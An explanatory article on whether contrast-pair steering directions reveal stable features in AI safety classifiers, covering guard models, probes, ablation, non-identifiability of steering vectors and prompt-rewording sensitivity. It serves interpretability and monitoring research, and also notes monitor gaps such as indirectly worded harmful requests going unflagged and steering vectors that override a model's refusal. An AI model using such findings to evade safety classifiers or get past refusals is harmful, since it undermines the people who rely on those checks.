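# Contrast-pair steering directions as evidence of stable features in safety classifiers

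## What is a contrast-pair direction, and what decision is it meant to explain?

To compute a contrast-pair direction, researchers run a language model on two sets of prompts chosen to differ in one respect, such as whether the request is harmful, and record the numbers the model computes partway through. The direction is the vector they get by subtracting the average for one set from the average for the other. Many papers treat it as the model's representation of whatever distinguished the two sets. Adding the vector to the model's internal numbers while it runs often changes the output, so people use these directions both to control models and to explain them.

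A safety classifier is any system that labels a request, or a response to one, as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chat models use these classifiers to decide what to block. People who rely on the labels want to know whether they depend on the harm in a request or on something that usually accompanies it, such as blunt phrasing, and a contrast-pair direction looks like a way to find out.

### Activations, layers and positions

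A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. At each token position, each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. The update depends on that vector and, through a mechanism called attention, on the vectors at earlier positions. The running vector at a position is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is an activation. In GPT-2-XL, an older model that *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) uses as an example, an activation has 1,600 numbers. The three main models in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) have 28, 48 and 64 layers.

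After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce that token next.

Most work on directions takes activations from the last token. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) gives the usual reason, that attention lets the last token's vector contain information from all the text before it. Many classifiers also produce their verdict at that position, which is a second reason to use it.

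### How safety classifiers reach a verdict

Guard models are language models trained to output a safety label. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) made one, *Llama Guard*, by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Its input contains a numbered list of harm categories, the conversation, an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the assistant's, and a required output format. The first line of the output must be "safe" or "unsafe", each a single token. If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the violated categories. Because the label comes first, the probability of that first token can serve as the classifier's score. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a later guard model, derives its confidence score the same way.

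Other guard models use different labels. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) trained a Mistral model on about 87,000 examples to judge, in one output, whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Qwen3Guard, which Qwen (2025) built on the Qwen3 models, has a third label, "controversial", for content whose safety depends on context or policy. Users can count controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

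Qwen3Guard also has a streaming version that classifies each token as a response comes in. It uses small classification layers attached to the model's last hidden state instead of writing a label.

A general model can do the same job without special training if someone asks it for a yes/no judgement. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues did this with vision-language models, which take an image together with text. They instructed the models to answer "Yes" if the combination of image and request was safe and "No" if it was unsafe. They then subtracted one word's logit from the other's at the final position, without generating any text.

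The third kind of classifier is a probe, a small classifier that works on the activations of another model, usually the chat model it protects. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, sums the results and adds a constant. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) trained a linear probe on the last token of each request, along with an attention probe that learns which tokens to weight most. Karne also rebuilt Latent Guard, which needs hardly any training because its score is an activation's similarity to the average activation on 100 harmful prompts minus its similarity to the average on 100 harmless ones. Karne notes that probes are now in production use.

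A linear probe's weights are the direction in the protected model's activations that sets the probe's verdict, but they don't show which property of the text that direction tracks. In a guard model or a yes/no judge, even the direction is unknown at every layer except the last, where the output layer's weights for the two label tokens give it.

Some guards write out reasoning before they give a label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two such models, which take a developer's written policy and the content to classify, reason in text, and then state a conclusion. Because the policy is part of the input, a developer can change it without retraining the model. Developers can read the reasoning, but it is not a reliable record of what produced the label. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that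 it can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not match the policy. Directions are also harder to study in these guards, because the label depends on a long stretch of sampled text. Karne ran the 120-billion-parameter model three times on each request and took the majority verdict.

### From score to flag

Behind nearly all of these verdicts is a number. The verdict score is the classifier's score for one label minus its score for the other:

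z = logit(unsafe) − logit(safe)

A model that picks the likelier label calls the input unsafe when z is above 0. (Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their positive scores mean safe.) If the two label tokens together have nearly all the probability, z also determines the probability of "unsafe": a score of 0 corresponds to 50%, and a score of 1 to about 73%. The two tokens usually do have nearly all the probability, but this is worth checking. "Yes" and "No" together had at least 99.7% in the three main models in Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues' work, but only 42% in Muse Glimmer, a newer model.

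Operators can raise the threshold above 0 to flag fewer inputs or lower it to flag more, and this choice can matter as much as the model. Qwen tested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in strict and loose modes, which use the same weights. It measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines how much unsafe content a classifier catches with how often its flags are right. On Aegis, a dataset with strict labels, the model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, which has more permissive labels, it scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode.

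The flag rate is the share of inputs that a classifier marks unsafe at a fixed threshold. On safe inputs this share is the false-positive rate, and on unsafe inputs it is the recall. Researchers commonly fix the false-positive rate first and then measure recall. Karne set every threshold so that the classifier flagged 1% of 10,000 benign prompts.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the classifier scores a random unsafe input above a random safe one. It does not depend on a threshold. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking.

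A classifier can have a high AUROC and still miss many harmful requests. On Karne's 647 indirectly worded harmful requests, WildGuard reached an AUROC of 0.96 but flagged only 54%. This is possible because AUROC is high when harmful requests outscore most benign prompts, but a request is flagged at Karne's threshold only if it outscores 99% of them.

If a steering intervention adds the same amount to every input's verdict score, the ranking of inputs and the AUROC do not change, but the flag rate may rise from almost zero to 100%. A large change in flag rate therefore does not imply that the classifier has become better or worse at telling safe inputs from unsafe ones.

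### Extracting a direction and intervening with it

Take N contrast pairs. A good example of a pair comes from Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues, who show a model a railing at a cliff edge and ask whether it is all right to stand *behind* the railing, or *beyond* it. Write uᵢ for the activation on the unsafe prompt of pair i and sᵢ for the activation on the safe one, at the same layer and at matching positions. The difference-in-means direction is

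d = (1/N) Σᵢ (uᵢ − sᵢ)

This equals the mean of all the u's minus the mean of all the s's, so the result doesn't depend on which safe prompt is paired with which unsafe one. Writing the prompts as matched pairs still matters, because whatever the two prompts in a pair share tends to cancel. In the railing example, they share everything except one word and its consequences. Many published directions are computed from prompts that aren't matched this way. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of steering methods, uses harmful prompts from one dataset and benign instructions from another, which is common practice. Any average difference in length, topic or phrasing between the two datasets can then end up in d along with the difference in harmfulness.

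Steering adds a multiple of the direction to an activation h while the model runs:

h′ = h + αd

The number α sets the strength, and α = 1 moves the activation by the average gap between the two sides. Researchers also have to choose the layer and the token positions, usually by trial and error. Siu and colleagues search over the model's middle layers and whole-number strengths from −3 to 3, and they discard settings that change the model's output on ordinary instructions too much. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies a weakness in the formula, which does not account for how much of the target behaviour is already present. It shifts every activation by the same amount, whether the input was close to the threshold or far from it.

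Directional ablation removes the direction. With d̂ for d scaled to length 1,

h′ = h − (h · d̂) d̂

where h · d̂ is the amount of h that lies along d̂. After this step the activation has no component in that direction. A later layer could write the component back, so researchers usually ablate at several layers. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues do it at five neighbouring layers, Siu and colleagues throughout the model.

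Two other methods are common. One takes the first principal component of the differences uᵢ − sᵢ, the line along which they vary most. The other trains a linear probe to separate the two sides and uses its weight vector. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) shows why neither has to agree with the mean difference d. If every pair differed by exactly the same vector, the mean difference would recover that vector, but the principal component would be undefined because the differences would not vary. A probe's weights depend on how training went, and may have roughly the right direction but the wrong length.

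Im and Li also prove that adding the mean difference to the activations on one side brings them closer to their partners on the other, in average squared distance, than adding any other fixed vector. In their tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, the mean difference did best on most behaviours. On multiple-choice questions about refusal, steering with it gave 90% accuracy, against 80% for probe weights and 64% for the principal component of the differences. This is a good reason to prefer d for steering but a weaker reason to prefer it as an explanation, because the theorem covers only where activations lie and not what the later layers do with them.

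### A worked example in two dimensions

Imagine a classifier whose activations have only two numbers, x and y, and three contrast pairs with these values:

| Pair | Safe prompt | Unsafe prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (3, 2) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 3) | (3, 3) | (3, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (2, 2) | (1, 2) |

The differences sum to (6, 3), so d = (2, 1). Let the verdict score be z = x − 1.5, with a threshold of 0. This classifier gets all six prompts right.

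A new request with activation (0.5, 1) has a score of −1, so the classifier judges it safe, with a probability of about 27% for "unsafe". Adding d (α = 1) moves the activation to (2.5, 2) and the score to +1, which changes the verdict to unsafe, at 73%, even though the text of the request is the same. With α = 0.5, the score would be exactly at the threshold. In general, the score changes by α times the inner product of d and the classifier's weights on the activation. Here those weights are (1, 0) and the inner product is 2. In a real model, the later layers are nonlinear, so this relation holds only approximately and for small changes to the activation.

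Ablation in the same example sends both prompts of pair 1 to the point (−0.2, 0.4), where both score −1.7. The average score gap across the three pairs falls from 2 to 0. But all six prompts are now classified as safe, and the safe prompt in each pair has moved too. Zero is not a neutral value for the component, so one method in Siu and colleagues' benchmark instead moves the component to its average on the negative side of the contrast.

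After the usual first step of subtracting the mean, the first principal component of the three differences points along (1, −1), about 72 degrees from d. Without that step, it is within about 6 degrees of d, so the "principal components" reported in two papers may be quite different vectors.

### From activation addition to an inference about classifiers

The method began as a way to control generated text. In 2023, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* introduced activation addition, which takes a single pair of prompts, subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's, multiplies the difference by an "injection coefficient" and adds the result at the start of a new prompt. Middle layers worked best. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023; ACL 2024) replaced the single pair with hundreds, because averaging over many varied pairs reduces the noise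 from the particulars of any one pair. The pairs were multiple-choice questions that ended in opposite answer letters, and the method added the averaged difference at every position after the prompt. Contrastive activation addition is now an older technique, but its difference in means is still the standard starting point, including for studies of safety classifiers.

Those studies use steering to explain a classifier's decisions rather than control them. A researcher computes a direction from prompts that differ in harmfulness, adds it to a classifier's activations, sees the verdict change, and concludes that the classifier bases its verdict on harmfulness. Karne makes a similar argument about explicitness, meaning how directly a request states its aim. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues make one about a direction that separates safe from unsafe combinations. Both studies also present evidence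 other than steering.

The two-dimensional example shows why such further evidence is needed. Suppose that x measures how harmful a request is and y measures how bluntly it is phrased. The classifier above depends only on x. A second classifier, with score z = y − 1.5, depends only on bluntness, but it still labels five of the six prompts correctly because the harmful prompts in these pairs also tend to be blunt. It gives the new request at (0.5, 1) a score of −0.5 and so labels it safe. Adding d = (2, 1), the direction that the researcher named "harm", raises the score to +0.5 and flips the verdict, just as it did for the first classifier. A researcher who concluded from this flip that the classifier uses harmfulness would be right about the first classifier but wrong about the second.

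## What would show that a classifier uses a direction?

The same steering vector flipped both the classifier that depends on harmfulness and the one that depends on bluntness, so a researcher can't tell from a flip which of the two they have. The word "uses" adds to the difficulty, because people who say that a classifier uses a direction may mean any of five things, each with its own test.

| Claim | Meaning | Test |
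|---|---|---|
| Readability | An activation's position along the direction predicts the concept | Choose a cut-off on some prompts and predict the labels of others |
| Sufficiency | Adding the direction changes the verdict | Steer safe inputs towards unsafe, and the reverse, and record the verdict score |
| Necessity | Without the direction, the verdict difference disappears | Ablate it and compare the scores of matched safe and unsafe inputs |
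| Specificity | Other directions do not have this effect, and other outputs stay the same | Repeat with random controls and other directions of equal length, and check inputs and questions that the direction should not affect |
| Stability | All of this holds for other wordings and data | Recompute the direction from reworded prompts and new datasets, and rerun the tests |

A direction that passes all five tests is a stable feature.

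### How one claim can hold while the next fails

Readability is the easiest claim to show and the least informative. In the two-dimensional example, y alone correctly predicts harm for five of the six prompts, but adding any amount of y to an activation leaves the harm classifier's score, x − 1.5, unchanged.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) measures a related gap in real models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. The effect of ablating one of these directions has two parts. The average part depends on how active the direction is on average, and the sensitivity part depends on whether the direction is most active where the output is most sensitive to it. A probe can support an estimate of only the average part. Across four models, the sensitivity part was larger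 than the average part in 17% to 52% of estimates, and including it reversed the sign of the estimated effect in 4% to 26%.

A direction can be sufficient for an unsafe verdict without being necessary if the classifier has another way to detect harm. Suppose a guard model detects harmful requests both by their topic and by the objects they name, and flags a request if either check is positive. Adding the topic direction to a harmless request flips the verdict to unsafe, but removing it from a harmful request may change nothing, because the object check still flags the request. If the model instead flags a request only when both checks are positive, removing the topic direction clears a harmful request, but adding it to a harmless one has no effect. A failed steering attempt is therefore weak evidence that a classifier does not use a direction.

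A direction can pass the other tests and still fail on specificity. For example, a guard model might answer yes or no to several questions, such as whether a request is harmful and whether a response is a refusal. Near its last layer, the model will have a direction that separates "yes" from "no". This direction predicts the harm verdict. Adding it flips the verdict, and removing it closes the gap between harmful and harmless requests. The same tests also succeed for the refusal question, because the direction represents the yes-or-no answer, not harm in particular.

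Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model answered "entailment" for every contradiction. For their steering vector, they took the mean difference between activations on items the model got right and items it got wrong. Adding the vector at layer 13 of 16 corrected all the contradictions, but it also reduced accuracy on 500 entailment items from 99.6% to 40.4%, with 298 false "contradiction" answers.

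The vector was built from the difference between items the model got right and items it got wrong. The first group were all entailments and the second all contradictions, so the vector also separated the two labels. On three other benchmarks, adding a constant to the label's logit produced the same accuracy as steering. Steering only at the label token had the full effect, while steering only during the reasoning before it had none. In a safety classifier, an intervention like this would amount to moving the threshold.

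Yuan and Vlachos's claim that no steering strength fixed the contradictions without breaking the entailments conflicts with their own table. It lists perfect accuracy on the whole benchmark at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and a collapse only at 1.5, the strength they used. If the table is right, a weaker intervention would have passed their test.

A direction can pass these tests without being stable across sets of prompts. For the bluntness classifier, with score y − 1.5, the direction d = (2, 1) predicts harm on the original prompts, flips the verdict when added and closes the average gap when removed. With thousands of dimensions instead of two, random directions would barely move the score, so d would probably pass for specific as well. But if the harmful prompts are rewritten to be no blunter than the harmless ones, the direction becomes (2, 0), and adding it does not change the score.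 The choice of prompts also affects how well steering works. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering succeeds more often when the individual pair differences point the same way.

### Why many vectors can have the same effect

Even a clean sufficiency result leaves open which direction produced it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that no steering result can settle this, because infinitely many vectors have the same effect. Their main argument is short. For a small intervention, adding αv to an activation changes the output logits by about

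αJv

where J is the matrix of how strongly each logit responds to each number in the activation. If v₀ is a vector with Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ change the output equally. The vectors with Jv₀ = 0 form the null space of J, and any of them can be added to v without changing the result.

The size of the null space determines how much room this leaves. Venkatesh and Kurapath consider a typical model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and 4,000-dimensional activations. Such a model could have no null space, since 50,000 logits are enough to register a change in each of the 4,000 dimensions. They expect a large null space in practice, because earlier work suggests that a network's output is sensitive to relatively few directions, but they did not measure its size.

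The argument is much stronger for a safety classifier because only the verdict score matters. J shrinks to a single row g, and a vector has no first-order effect on the score for a given input if it is perpendicular to g. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, the vectors perpendicular to g form a 4,095-dimensional subspace. In a linear probe, g is the weight vector for every input and the result is exact. In a guard model, g varies by input, so a vector that has no effect on one verdict may change another. The paper's proof assumes that the null space is the same for every prompt, which may not be true in a deep network.

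In the two-dimensional example, the harm classifier's score is x − 1.5, so adding either (2, 1) or (2, −4) raises it by 2. These vectors are at right angles, so a researcher who compared them by angle would conclude that they have nothing in common, although the classifier responds to them identically.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also point out that one can transform a layer's activations by any invertible matrix and undo the transformation in the next layer's weights. This changes the steering vector but not the outputs. As they acknowledge, this matters little for a particular classifier, because its weights are fixed.

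They also tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of three traits (formality, politeness and humour), they computed a mean difference v from 50 contrast pairs, then generated text with v and with v plus a random component orthogonal to it. They scored each text for the trait using word lists and stylistic features. With ten random components per trait, the average difference between the two sets of scores was 0.08 standard deviations in Qwen and 0.10 in Llama. Both are well below 0.2, the usual threshold for a small effect.

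This result is much weaker than it looks, because adding an orthogonal component to v leaves all of v in the perturbed vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath also chose the component's size so that the sum would be about as long as v, which by Pythagoras's theorem requires the component to be small. A perturbed vector 1% longer than v is only 8 degrees away from it. The fact that two such similar vectors produce similar text is little evidence about whether v is unique.

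The later layers did respond to the added component. In an appendix, Venkatesh and Kurapath added an orthogonal component as long as v and compared next-token logits. The logits under the perturbed vector were 0.49 to 0.90 times as far from the logits under v as those under a random direction were. This ratio would be 0 if the component had no effect. They count any ratio below 1 as support for their theory, but a model that responded equally to every direction would give a ratio of about 0.71. This is because the perturbed vector is one length of v away from v, while a random vector of the same length as v is about 1.41 lengths away. The six ratios they report average 0.70.

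Steering with the orthogonal component alone is the most informative test, because the theory predicts that an ignored component has no effect. In the experiment, this component scored 96% to 101% as high as v. It is more likely that the scoring method was barely sensitive to steering of any kind than that 30 random directions per model all happened to encode the right trait.

The first version of the paper claimed that contrast prompts from several environments could restore uniqueness. In the current version, Venkatesh and Kurapath repeated the comparison with standard prompts, new topics, new genres and safety-related prompts, and concluded that varied prompts are not enough. The differences ranged from 0.21 to 0.63 standard deviations over 24 combinations of model, trait and environment. All 24 exceed their own equivalence limit of 0.2, so these results are poor support for either claim.

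The algebra does not depend on the experiment, so a steering effect in a classifier identifies at most the part of a vector that the verdict score responds to. To measure how large that part is, a researcher can estimate g, split the vector into the part along g and the remainder, and add each part separately. In the example, (2, 1) splits into (2, 0), which has the whole effect, and (0, 1), which has none.

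### Eight hundred orthogonal vectors for writing code

Vectors that do not contain one another are better evidence against uniqueness. A 2024 experiment with the small chat model Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat produced more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that each make the model write code. It began with a vector of length 7, added at layer 8, that made the model answer in Python. An optimiser then searched for an orthogonal vector that would produce the same activations at layer 16, and repeated the search with each new vector required to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The model's activations have 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,048 mutually orthogonal vectors could exist. Vectors found from the high 800s on worked less reliably, and after about 1,550 their lengths fell towards zero.

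The new vectors had lengths of around 20, much longer than the original. Some of them had no effect when scaled down to length 7, and the model refused the test request as it normally would.

One explanation is that a model might represent a common concept in several ways so that it can combine the concept with many others, using whichever representation interferes least. If so, there should be more vectors for common concepts than for rare ones. However, the same procedure seems to have found around 800 vectors that make the model respond as an alien species, which is unlikely to be a common concept. The vectors may also be artefacts of optimisation that resemble nothing the model produces by itself. Their length is consistent with this, but they worked on prompts other than the one used to find them. A more specific proposal is that each vector promotes a different token that often begins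 a piece of code, and the model then continues in code.

The explanation closest to the null-space argument is that there is one direction for writing code and every vector contains a little of it, just as (2, −4) contains some of x. If 800 mutually orthogonal vectors share one direction equally, the cosine between each vector and that direction can be at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. A vector of length 20 would then push at most 0.7 along the shared direction. The original vector, at length 7, would give the same push with a cosine of 0.1, so the numbers are at least compatible with this explanation.

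When steered with the average of 20 vectors, the model refused, even though averaging preserves their shared component. If the effect were proportional to that component, the average would have worked as well as any one of the vectors. Averaging orthogonal vectors gives a shorter vector, and once the average was long enough again, the model wrote code. The response is therefore not linear, and a calculation based on g alone will miss some of it.

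Optimising for a vector that flips a classifier's verdict will probably produce one, and then another at right angles to it. A contrast-pair direction has the advantage of being defined by prompts rather than by the verdict it is supposed to explain.

### Does effective steering recreate a natural state?

A long enough vector may change a verdict merely because it moves the activation to a point that no prompt produces. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, strictly speaking, steering always does this. A model with a limited context length can receive only finitely many prompts, so it can produce only finitely many activations in a continuous space. The probability that adding a mean-difference vector to one of them exactly produces another is zero. But the theorem applies even when the difference is tiny. Mishra and colleagues leave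 open how close steered activations come to natural ones, and a classifier could well treat two nearly identical activations alike.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compare steering with the model's own activations. They first demonstrate an edit that changes something the model uses. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. The state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They edited the activation at the current state's token to encode the opposite bit, leaving the text unchanged. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for control edits in other directions. When they changed the next move, the prediction changed accordingly, which a vector that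 merely favoured one answer could not achieve.

They then steered the same model with a function vector, the average output of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task. This produced the intended next state in 64% of cases, in the version of the task where the edit had succeeded in 80%. The two interventions looked similar from their outputs, but the median cosine between them was only 0.25, and at most 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the subspace that the edit had changed.

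Shih and colleagues' main test uses two ordinary language tasks, changing verbs from present to past tense in a Qwen model and translating English words into Spanish in a Llama model. Each prompt gives ten examples and then a query. In a shuffled version of the prompt, the examples have the wrong answers, so they no longer demonstrate the task. Shih and colleagues tried several ways of changing the last token's activation to restore the right answer on the shuffled prompt. As a reference, they copied in the activations from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer. This produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts and multiplied its odds against the alternative by about 82 in Qwen and 14 in Llama. The table gives the other effects as fractions of that gain, measured in log-probability.

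| Change to the last token's activation | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt activation, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, natural scale | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector, usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Four other directions, same length as the function vector | 0.175 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |

"Natural scale" means the function vector was shortened to the distance between the activations on correct and shuffled prompts. At its usual strength, the vector was 77 times as long as the typical distance in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. So the steering that worked was far larger than the natural change, and neither the natural activation nor the shortened vector had much effect at that layer. Only Llama's result was specific when compared with the other directions. In Qwen, three of the four comparison directions did better than the task's function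 vector. Two of these were differences between activations on correct and shuffled prompts from the same task, but the third was another task's function vector. Only the random direction did clearly worse.

The one-layer copy may have failed because the chosen layers were early (block 7 in Qwen and block 8 in Llama). The examples that define the task are at earlier tokens, and the last token may not have collected that information yet. Later layers would then read it from the shuffled examples. Shih and colleagues note that the relevant state could be elsewhere, spread over several activations, or built later. They also chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there. Function vectors also differ from contrast-pair directions, so the factors of 77 and 26 don't carry over to steering in safety classifiers.

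The tests themselves carry over to classifiers and take little compute. For a contrast-pair direction, α = 1 is the natural scale because it shifts the activation by the average gap between the two sides. A verdict that flips at α = 1 is therefore better evidence than one that flips only at α = 20. The equivalent of the correct-prompt copy is to copy the activation at one layer from the run on a pair's unsafe prompt into the run on its safe prompt, and see whether the verdict changes too. This test would work equally well on the yes/no verdicts that Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues traced.

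### How models respond to contrast-pair directions

Models respond differently to contrast-pair directions than to arbitrary ones. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) builds on the observation that disturbing an early activation has little effect on later layers until the disturbance reaches a certain size, a pattern known as an activation plateau. Such a plateau could also explain why the code-writing vectors stopped working when shortened.

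The theory under test is that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions. The concepts' directions would then overlap slightly, and the model would have to suppress the resulting noise without suppressing the concepts. If that is right, a push along one concept's direction should get past the plateau at a smaller size than a push divided between two concepts.

In one experiment, researchers built directions from at least 30 matched pairs each, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They rotated the activation at an early layer towards one direction, or towards a mixture of two, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. An exponent p summarises the result. If p is 2, only the size of the rotation matters, and a mixture works as well as a pure direction. If p is above 2, the pure directions have a special status. For contrast-pair directions, p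 was about 2.3, and this result held in six models from different families. For random directions and for principal components of ordinary activations, p was about 2.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested sparse-autoencoder directions in only one model, where the values were above 2 but below those for contrast-pair directions. This weakens an earlier result on three of the same models, in which sparse-autoencoder directions mostly looked no different from random ones, while contrast-pair directions had an effect at much smaller disturbances.

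The difference between 2 and 2.3 is consistent but small. With two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture has to go about 5% further than a pure direction to leave the plateau. The measure is the overall change in later activations, which may not include a change in the verdict. The concepts that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested also included language, register and verb tense, which are properties of wording. A direction can therefore have a special status in a model and still represent how a request is phrased rather than whether it is harmful.

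## How much does a direction change when its prompts change?

If a direction represents harm and not the phrasing of particular prompts, recomputing it from other prompts should give nearly the same vector. Researchers can resample the prompts, using others of the same form, such as a second batch of questions from the same dataset. They can also reword the prompts, keeping the content but changing the form, for instance by putting an instruction before each question. In both cases, they usually compare the old and new vectors by their cosine, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

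### Resampling and sampling noise

Suppose the pair differences uᵢ − sᵢ scatter around a true mean difference. Write S for the squared length of that true mean and N for the total variance of the pair differences, summed over all dimensions. The average of n pairs equals the true mean plus an error with a squared length of about N/n. The errors in two independent samples are unrelated, so the inner product of the two averages is about S, while each average has a squared length of about S + N/n. Their cosine is therefore about

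S / (S + N/n)

With S = 1 and N = 50, the cosine between the two estimates is 0.50 at 50 pairs and 0.91 at 500. Each estimate is closer to the true mean than to the other estimate, because the true mean has no error. The cosine between an estimate and the true mean is the square root of the expression above, or 0.71 at 50 pairs and 0.95 at 500.

Said, Oguntade and colleagues measured this kind of agreement for sentiment in four language models (*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, 2026). Each pair was a pleased and an annoyed message about the same topic. They repeatedly split 15 topics into two halves, computed a direction from each half (about 30 pairs) and averaged the cosines between the two directions. They kept all pairs on a topic in the same half, because a topic in both halves would have raised the agreement. At the last token, the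 cosines were 0.74 to 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba.

If the formula holds here, reaching 0.9 would take about 40 pairs for the best English result and about 2,400 for the worst Yoruba result. These figures are rough because pairs on the same topic are not independent. A probe at the layer with the worst Yoruba result classified 62.5% of messages correctly, so a working probe does not guarantee a reproducible direction.

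A high cosine rules out sampling noise, but not a confound that every pair shares. If the unsafe prompt is the longer one in every pair, length contributes to every difference, and so to the true mean. This increases S, and adding pairs makes the estimate of that mean more precise without removing the effect of length. Said and colleagues found an example in the Yoruba data. At one layer of the AfroLlama model, the sentiment direction had a split-half cosine of 0.94, higher than any of the last-token results above, but its cosine with a direction for sentence length was 0.997. They would have selected this layer if they hadn't had a rule excluding such layers.

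Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, contains a similar case that is easier to miss. In some of the prompt sets, every positive prompt began with the same instruction encouraging a behaviour, and every negative prompt began with the same instruction discouraging it. With these prompts, ten pairs were enough in most datasets to produce a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the full-data vector. Resampling changed the questions but not the two instructions, so any effect of the instructions' wording on the vector was present in every sample.

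### Rewording

Sampling noise also lowers the cosine between directions from different wordings. If r₁ and r₂ are the resampling cosines within each wording, the observed cosine is about √(r₁r₂) times the cosine between the two true means. A cosine of 0.25 between wordings is therefore weak evidence of a difference if r₁ and r₂ are both only 0.3, since correcting for noise raises it to 0.83. If both are 0.99, the correction is negligible and the two directions do differ.

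Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, directly compared the effects of resampling and rewording on directions for evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model registers that someone is testing it. Noël wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that suggest ordinary use, and combined them into 36 contrasts around identical task texts. In ten models from four families, two directions from the same contrast but separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while two directions from different contrasts had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

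That average includes pairs of contrasts that have one framing in common. Noël attributes 27% of the variance in the directions to a part common to all contrasts, 40% to the evaluation framing and 32% to the ordinary-use framing. These shares imply a cosine of only about 0.27 between directions with neither framing in common. Averaging each direction over six new framings per side would raise the cosine only to about 0.7, and reaching 0.9 would take around 24 per side.

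Adding more tasks would hardly change the direction, because the direction from a single task already had a cosine of 0.99 with the full one. Both sides of each contrast contained the same task text, so its effect nearly cancelled, leaving that of the framing. On another researcher's prompts, where the items varied in form, the direction from one item had a cosine of only 0.14 with the full direction, and the directions from separate halves of the set had a cosine of 0.93 with each other. A resampling cosine close to 1 may therefore reflect how little the prompts vary.

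The choice of wording also changed the answer to whether larger models are more aware of being tested, a question on which researchers using these directions had reached opposite conclusions. For each of the 36 contrasts, Noël computed the correlation between model size and how well the direction separated test prompts from real requests, using four Qwen2.5 models. The correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Correlations over four models can easily be extreme by chance, but the slopes for each contrast were similar when Noël recomputed them on separate halves of the scoring items.

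Noël chose varied framings and did not measure how rewording changes a harm or refusal direction, so 0.37 is not an estimate for safety classifiers. The result does show that a direction can have a resampling cosine of almost 1 and still change a lot when the prompts are reworded.

### Seven ways to ask for the same behaviour

Unlike Noël, who only read directions out, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) also steered with them in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) and 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions. Each dataset tests one behaviour or attitude, such as whether the model would accept a change to its goals or whether it prefers a small immediate reward to a larger later one.

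They built the contrast in three ways: filling in the answer that shows the behaviour on one side and the opposite answer on the other, putting an encouraging or discouraging instruction before the question, or putting five worked examples before it. Using these alone and in combination gives seven prompt types. For each type and dataset, they computed a mean difference from 250 pairs at layer 13 and added it while the model answered 500 new questions. The test questions always had the same format.

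The vectors came from the same training questions, but their directions varied widely:

| Prompt types compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Any two of the seven | 0.07 to 0.86 |
| Both with the answer filled in | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| Both without it | 0.32 to 0.44 |
| Answer filled in, plus instruction, examples or both | 0.61 to 0.86 |

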